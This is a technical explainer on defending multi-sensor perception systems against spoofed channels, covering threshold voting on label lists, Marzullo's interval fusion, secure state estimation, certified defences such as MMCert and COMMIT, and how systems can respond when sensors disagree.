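With $n=3$ and $f=1$, a label needs two lists. "Drone" is on two and the others are on one each, so only "drone" survives.

The true label always survives if every honest list contains it. At least $n-f$ lists are honest, so the true label appears at least $n-f$ times whatever the forged lists contain.

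A false label can also survive. The forged lists can contribute $f$ appearances, so the false label needs another $n-2f$ from honest lists. With three channels and one forgery, it needs one honest list, and adding a fourth, honest channel raises that to two. If the attacker in the example had made the radar's list "helicopter", that label would have survived alongside "drone", because the microphone could not rule it out. "Bird" could not survive because neither honest list contained it.

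A channel that receives no useful signal should list every class, so that it doesn't rule out the true label. However, this weakens protection against spoofing. If the drone is too far away to hear, the microphone's list includes "bird". That list and the forged radar list are enough to keep "bird" as a possible label, so three channels then protect no better than two.

Choosing the label that appears most often is less safe than keeping every label that meets the threshold of $n-f$. Suppose two honest channels both list "drone" and "bird", and a forged one lists only "bird". "Bird" then appears three times and "drone" twice, so choosing the most frequent label would let the forged channel decide the result. The threshold keeps both labels, which is correct because the honest evidence is ambiguous.

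The designer has to choose $f$ in advance. In the first example, $f=0$ leaves no survivors, which proves that at least one list is wrong. With $f=2$, all three labels survive, so the result is useless. But a single survivor does not prove that the choice of $f$ was right. If the camera had misclassified the drone as a bird without being spoofed, "bird" would have been on two lists and "drone" on one, and the rule would have discarded the true label without warning.

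Longer lists are less likely to omit the true label, but they leave more false labels. If an attacker has forged one of the three channels, the true label may be kept only if the lists from the other two both contain it. To keep the risk of losing it below 1%, each of those two lists must then omit it no more than about 0.5% of the time.

### Measurements with a margin of error

In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) applied the same count to quantities such as temperature and position. Each sensor supplies an interval, and a correct sensor's interval contains the true value. If at most $f$ sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least $n-f$ intervals. Marzullo's algorithm returns the whole range from the smallest to the largest value that meets this condition.

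Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a drone. Radar gives 100 to 120 metres, the camera 110 to 180, and a laser 170 to 200. With $f=1$, the values that lie in at least two intervals are 110 to 120 and 170 to 180, so the algorithm returns 110 to 180. It includes the gap between 120 and 170 to keep the result a single interval. The radar and laser intervals do not overlap, so one of those sensors must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the readings. Labels such as "bird" and "drone" have no values between them, so there is no gap to fill.

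Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a proof-checking program to confirm that the result always contains the true value. He notes that Schmid and Schossmaier's method is generally preferable because small changes in the readings cause only small changes in its output, whereas Marzullo's result can change abruptly. If the laser's interval started at 180 metres, the fused range would still be 110 to 180, but if it started at 181, the range would shrink to 110 to 120.

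An interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to use. Marzullo proves that if $n \ge 2f+1$, the result is no wider than the $(2f+1)$th narrowest interval. With three sensors and one fault, this is the widest of the three. The bound is useful if software can recognise and reject absurdly wide intervals. Otherwise a forged sensor could report 0 to 1,000 metres, and the result could be wider than any honest interval. Marzullo shows that this cannot happen with more than $3f$ sensors.

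| Aim | Channels needed | One forged | Two forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a false label | $f+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| Identify the true label, if honest channels name it exactly | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Keep a fused interval no wider than some honest one, whatever the forged widths | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |

*Distributed Interval Voting with Node Failures of Various Types* (Parhami, 2007) considers several computers that exchange intervals and each calculate a result. A malicious computer can send different intervals to different recipients, so the others need extra rounds of messages to agree on what it sent. Reaching agreement with $f$ malicious computers also requires at least $3f+1$ computers in total. Parhami replaces each missing interval with one that covers all possible values, which is equivalent to listing every class when identifying an object.

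### Following a moving object

A motion check needs an accurate track, and an attacker may forge some of the sensors that supply it. Secure state estimation addresses this problem by using the way an object moves to compare readings taken at different times. The object's state, such as its position and speed, is a list of numbers $x^{(t)}$ that changes from one step to the next by a known rule:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}.$$

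The matrix $A$ describes the motion, $C$ describes what each sensor measures, and $y^{(t)}$ contains the readings. The attack $e^{(t)}$ is zero for honest sensors and can be anything for forged ones. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove that one can recover the state from $T$ sets of readings despite $q$ forged sensors exactly when

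$$\big|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\,\cup\,\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\,\cup\dots\cup\,\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\big| > 2q \quad\text{for every } z \ne 0.$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" means the set of sensors whose readings differ. Any two starting states must therefore produce different readings in more than $2q$ sensors at some point. If the readings differed in only $2q$ sensors, an attacker could forge $q$ of those to match the false state. The same readings would result if the false state were real and the attacker had forged the other $q$.

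Three sensors that all measure position meet this condition for $q=1$. Two states that differ only in speed give the same first readings, but all three readings differ at the next step. If one of the three sensors measures speed instead, the condition fails. Two states with the same speed but different positions then produce different readings in only two sensors, and if those two disagree, the speed reading cannot show which is wrong. The same applies to labels. If two channels disagree on whether an object is a drone or a helicopter, a third channel that cannot distinguish the two cannot resolve the disagreement.

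A system can correct for forged sensors only if they make up less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, the system can correct any number of forged sensors below half. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and simple real systems can be exceptions, as the speed sensor shows.

The best possible method looks for the smallest set of forged sensors that would explain the readings. The search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows, so Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For a single set of direct position readings, the faster method gives the median. It needs a stricter condition, because one sensor with very large readings can outweigh several others.

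The proof assumes known linear motion, no noise, and a fixed set of forged sensors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) deals with noisy sensors, where small forgeries may be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. A drone that turns unpredictably breaks the assumption of known motion unless the estimator knows its control inputs.

### Certificates for learned networks

A fusion network does not count lists, and Yang and colleagues defeated the standard networks they tested by attacking only one of the three inputs. A majority of clean channels therefore guarantees nothing unless the fusion rule uses it. Certified defences add a procedure around the network, with a proof that attacks below a certain size cannot change the result.

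In work by Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, the attacker knows the whole model and can change a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, video frames or audio samples. MMCert repeatedly picks a small random subset of the elements, runs the network on each subset, and returns the most common label. An attack can affect only the subsets that contain an altered element. If input $i$ has $N_i$ elements, of which the attacker alters $r_i$ and each subset contains $k_i$, the probability that a subset contains no altered elements is

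$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{N_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{N_i}{k_i}.$$

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a random subset produces the leading label and the runner-up. The attack can lower $p_A$ by at most $1-\rho$ and raise $p_B$ by at most $1-\rho$. Apart from a small rounding correction, the label cannot change if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho).$$

Wang and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises seven emotions from 3.6 seconds of video and sound. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples, and each random subset contained 5 frames and 1,000 audio samples. With 8 elements altered in each input, MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of clips. An earlier method, randomized ablation, guaranteed none. With 10 altered elements in each input, MMCert also guaranteed none.

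That zero results from testing too few subsets and does not mean that attacks would succeed. With 10 altered elements, the formula requires a lead of about 0.93. The tests used only 100 subsets per clip. Even if all 100 gave the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at the required confidence would be only 0.92, so no clip could have qualified. More subsets would help, but with more than 11 altered elements in each input, $\rho$ falls below one half and no lead is large enough.

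Most spoofing attacks alter far more of the input than these limits allow. Eight video frames last about a quarter of a second, and eight audio samples last less than half a millisecond. A loudspeaker alters nearly every sample for as long as it plays. In a second task, finding the road surface from a colour image and a depth image, the same formula allows only about 30 altered pixels in each image. The smallest patch in the PercepGuard simulations covered 400 pixels. If an attacker replaces a whole channel, $\rho$ is zero and the required lead is 2, which is impossible.

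MMCert also discards most of the input, which is likely to reduce accuracy on clean data. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on similarly reduced inputs because ordinary training gave poor results. They compared MMCert with randomized ablation at settings where the two had similar clean accuracy, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy MMCert loses relative to an unprotected network.

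*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera–LiDAR detectors against changes in the rotation or distance of a real car ahead. The attacker can rotate the car by up to 30 degrees either way or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres ahead, and both sensors record the change. COMMIT uses smoothing: it adds random noise to both inputs many times and takes the median output. It tests closely spaced angles or distances and calculates how much the result could change between them.

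Let $a$ and $b$ be limits on how far the camera and LiDAR data can be from the nearest tested case, each measured in units of the noise added to that input. The median confidence between tested cases is then at least the lowest value, over those cases, of the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each input changes by one unit of its noise, this is about the 8th percentile. A bigger change soon pushes it so close to zero that the guarantee becomes worthless.

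The tests used 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which COMMIT guaranteed a detection with confidence above 0.8, and the percentage in which it guaranteed a box that overlapped the true one by more than half.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: detected | Rotation: box | Distance: detected | Distance: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
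| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using two sensors did not always improve the guarantee. FocalsConv had the best result for detecting rotated cars, but it did worse than the camera alone when the distance changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends heavily on image features.

All four detectors scored 100% before any rotation or change in distance. When the car could turn by up to 20 degrees, CLOCs without smoothing detected it in every scene at all tested angles, and smoothing reduced this to 50%. When the car could turn by up to 30 degrees, smoothing raised the figure from 3% to 50%. The certificate relies on an assumption about how the data change between nearby angles, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment. The certificate covers a real car in an unusual position, but not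 a projected picture or injected LiDAR points.

Training on attacked examples is an alternative, but it provides no certified guarantee and can also reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that camera–LiDAR fusion usually resisted attacks on one sensor better than a single-sensor network did. When one fusion network was trained against attacks on the whole image, its mean average precision on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. Training against attacks on one sensor could also make a network more vulnerable to attacks on the other.

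### When the assumptions fail

The counting rules work only if $f$ covers everything an attacker can change at once. Suppose a system has four lists, based on appearance, keypoints, camera motion and sound. An attacker who controls the camera image may be able to forge the first three, and a rule that tolerates three forged lists needs seven in total. It is safer to combine the camera's cues into one list and count two channels, camera and sound. Even separate sensors may need to count as one if the same object can fool them all, as 3D-printed objects have fooled both cameras and LiDAR.

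Honest channels can all be wrong at once when they share training data. If no channel's training examples include a new kind of drone, all the lists may omit the true label even without an attack, and a majority of honest channels then gives no protection.

An attacker may also switch between sensors. If software collects readings over two seconds and the attacker forges the microphone in the first second and the radar in the next, both count towards $f$. Marzullo's method therefore assumes a limit on the total number of sensors that fail at any point during collection. It also requires all the readings to describe the same moment, so a delayed reading counts as wrong even if it was correct when taken.

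### Responding to disagreement

After applying one of these rules, a system may have several labels left or none. It can reject the object, ask a person, take another measurement, or continue in a way that is safe for every remaining label.

Rejection works well at a door or passport gate, where an honest person can try again or go to a desk. It helps a moving car little, because the car must still respond to the object ahead. A person who takes over the decision can sometimes use evidence that the system lacks, but needs time and may be fooled by the same disguise.

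Another measurement helps most if it uses a different channel or changes the conditions, because a second reading from a forged channel will probably repeat the forgery. The system could point another camera at the object from a different angle, or ask a delivery drone to make a random movement and check that the sound changes with it. These checks take time, and a boat at 20 knots covers about 300 metres in 30 seconds.

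Marzullo gives a precise meaning to continuing cautiously. In his example of a chemical vessel, a program may add a catalyst only if the pressure is high enough, so if the sensors give a range, the program should wait until every value in it is high enough. A relief valve should open if any value in the range is too high, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. The same reasoning applies to labels. A gate should open only if every surviving identity has permission, while a car should slow down if any surviving label is "pedestrian", since halving its speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter.

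An attacker can exploit each response. If disagreement between channels is enough to close an airport or stop a car, an attacker who wants that result doesn't need the system to accept a false identity. With two channels, forging either one is enough to cause the disagreement. Parhami describes a similar weakness in a rule that guarantees a correct decision only if every participant behaves correctly, because one faulty participant can prevent that decision.

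Asking a person to check alarms does not remove the problem, because an attacker can overload them. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds and the attacker causes an alarm every 20 seconds. After ten minutes, ten alarms are waiting, so a genuine one that arrives then will wait five minutes. The attacker can also cause harmless alarms for days until the staff stop responding quickly.

With enough channels, a system can often keep operating. In the example with the forged radar list, only "drone" survives, so the system can act on that label. It can also tell that the radar's list is wrong, because the list doesn't include "drone". Marzullo uses the same test to find faulty sensors. Removing a faulty sensor reduces both $n$ and $f$ by one, which improves the protection against any remaining faults. But if the sensor was only briefly wrong, leaving it out permanently would mean the attacker needs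 to forge fewer channels next time.

A forgery that stays close to the truth is harder to dismiss. If the radar's list were "helicopter", both "drone" and "helicopter" would remain possible, and there would be no way to tell which list was wrong. An airport that closes for drones but not for helicopters would then have to choose between closing and waiting for more evidence, and an attacker could force that choice whenever a drone was near enough to hear.
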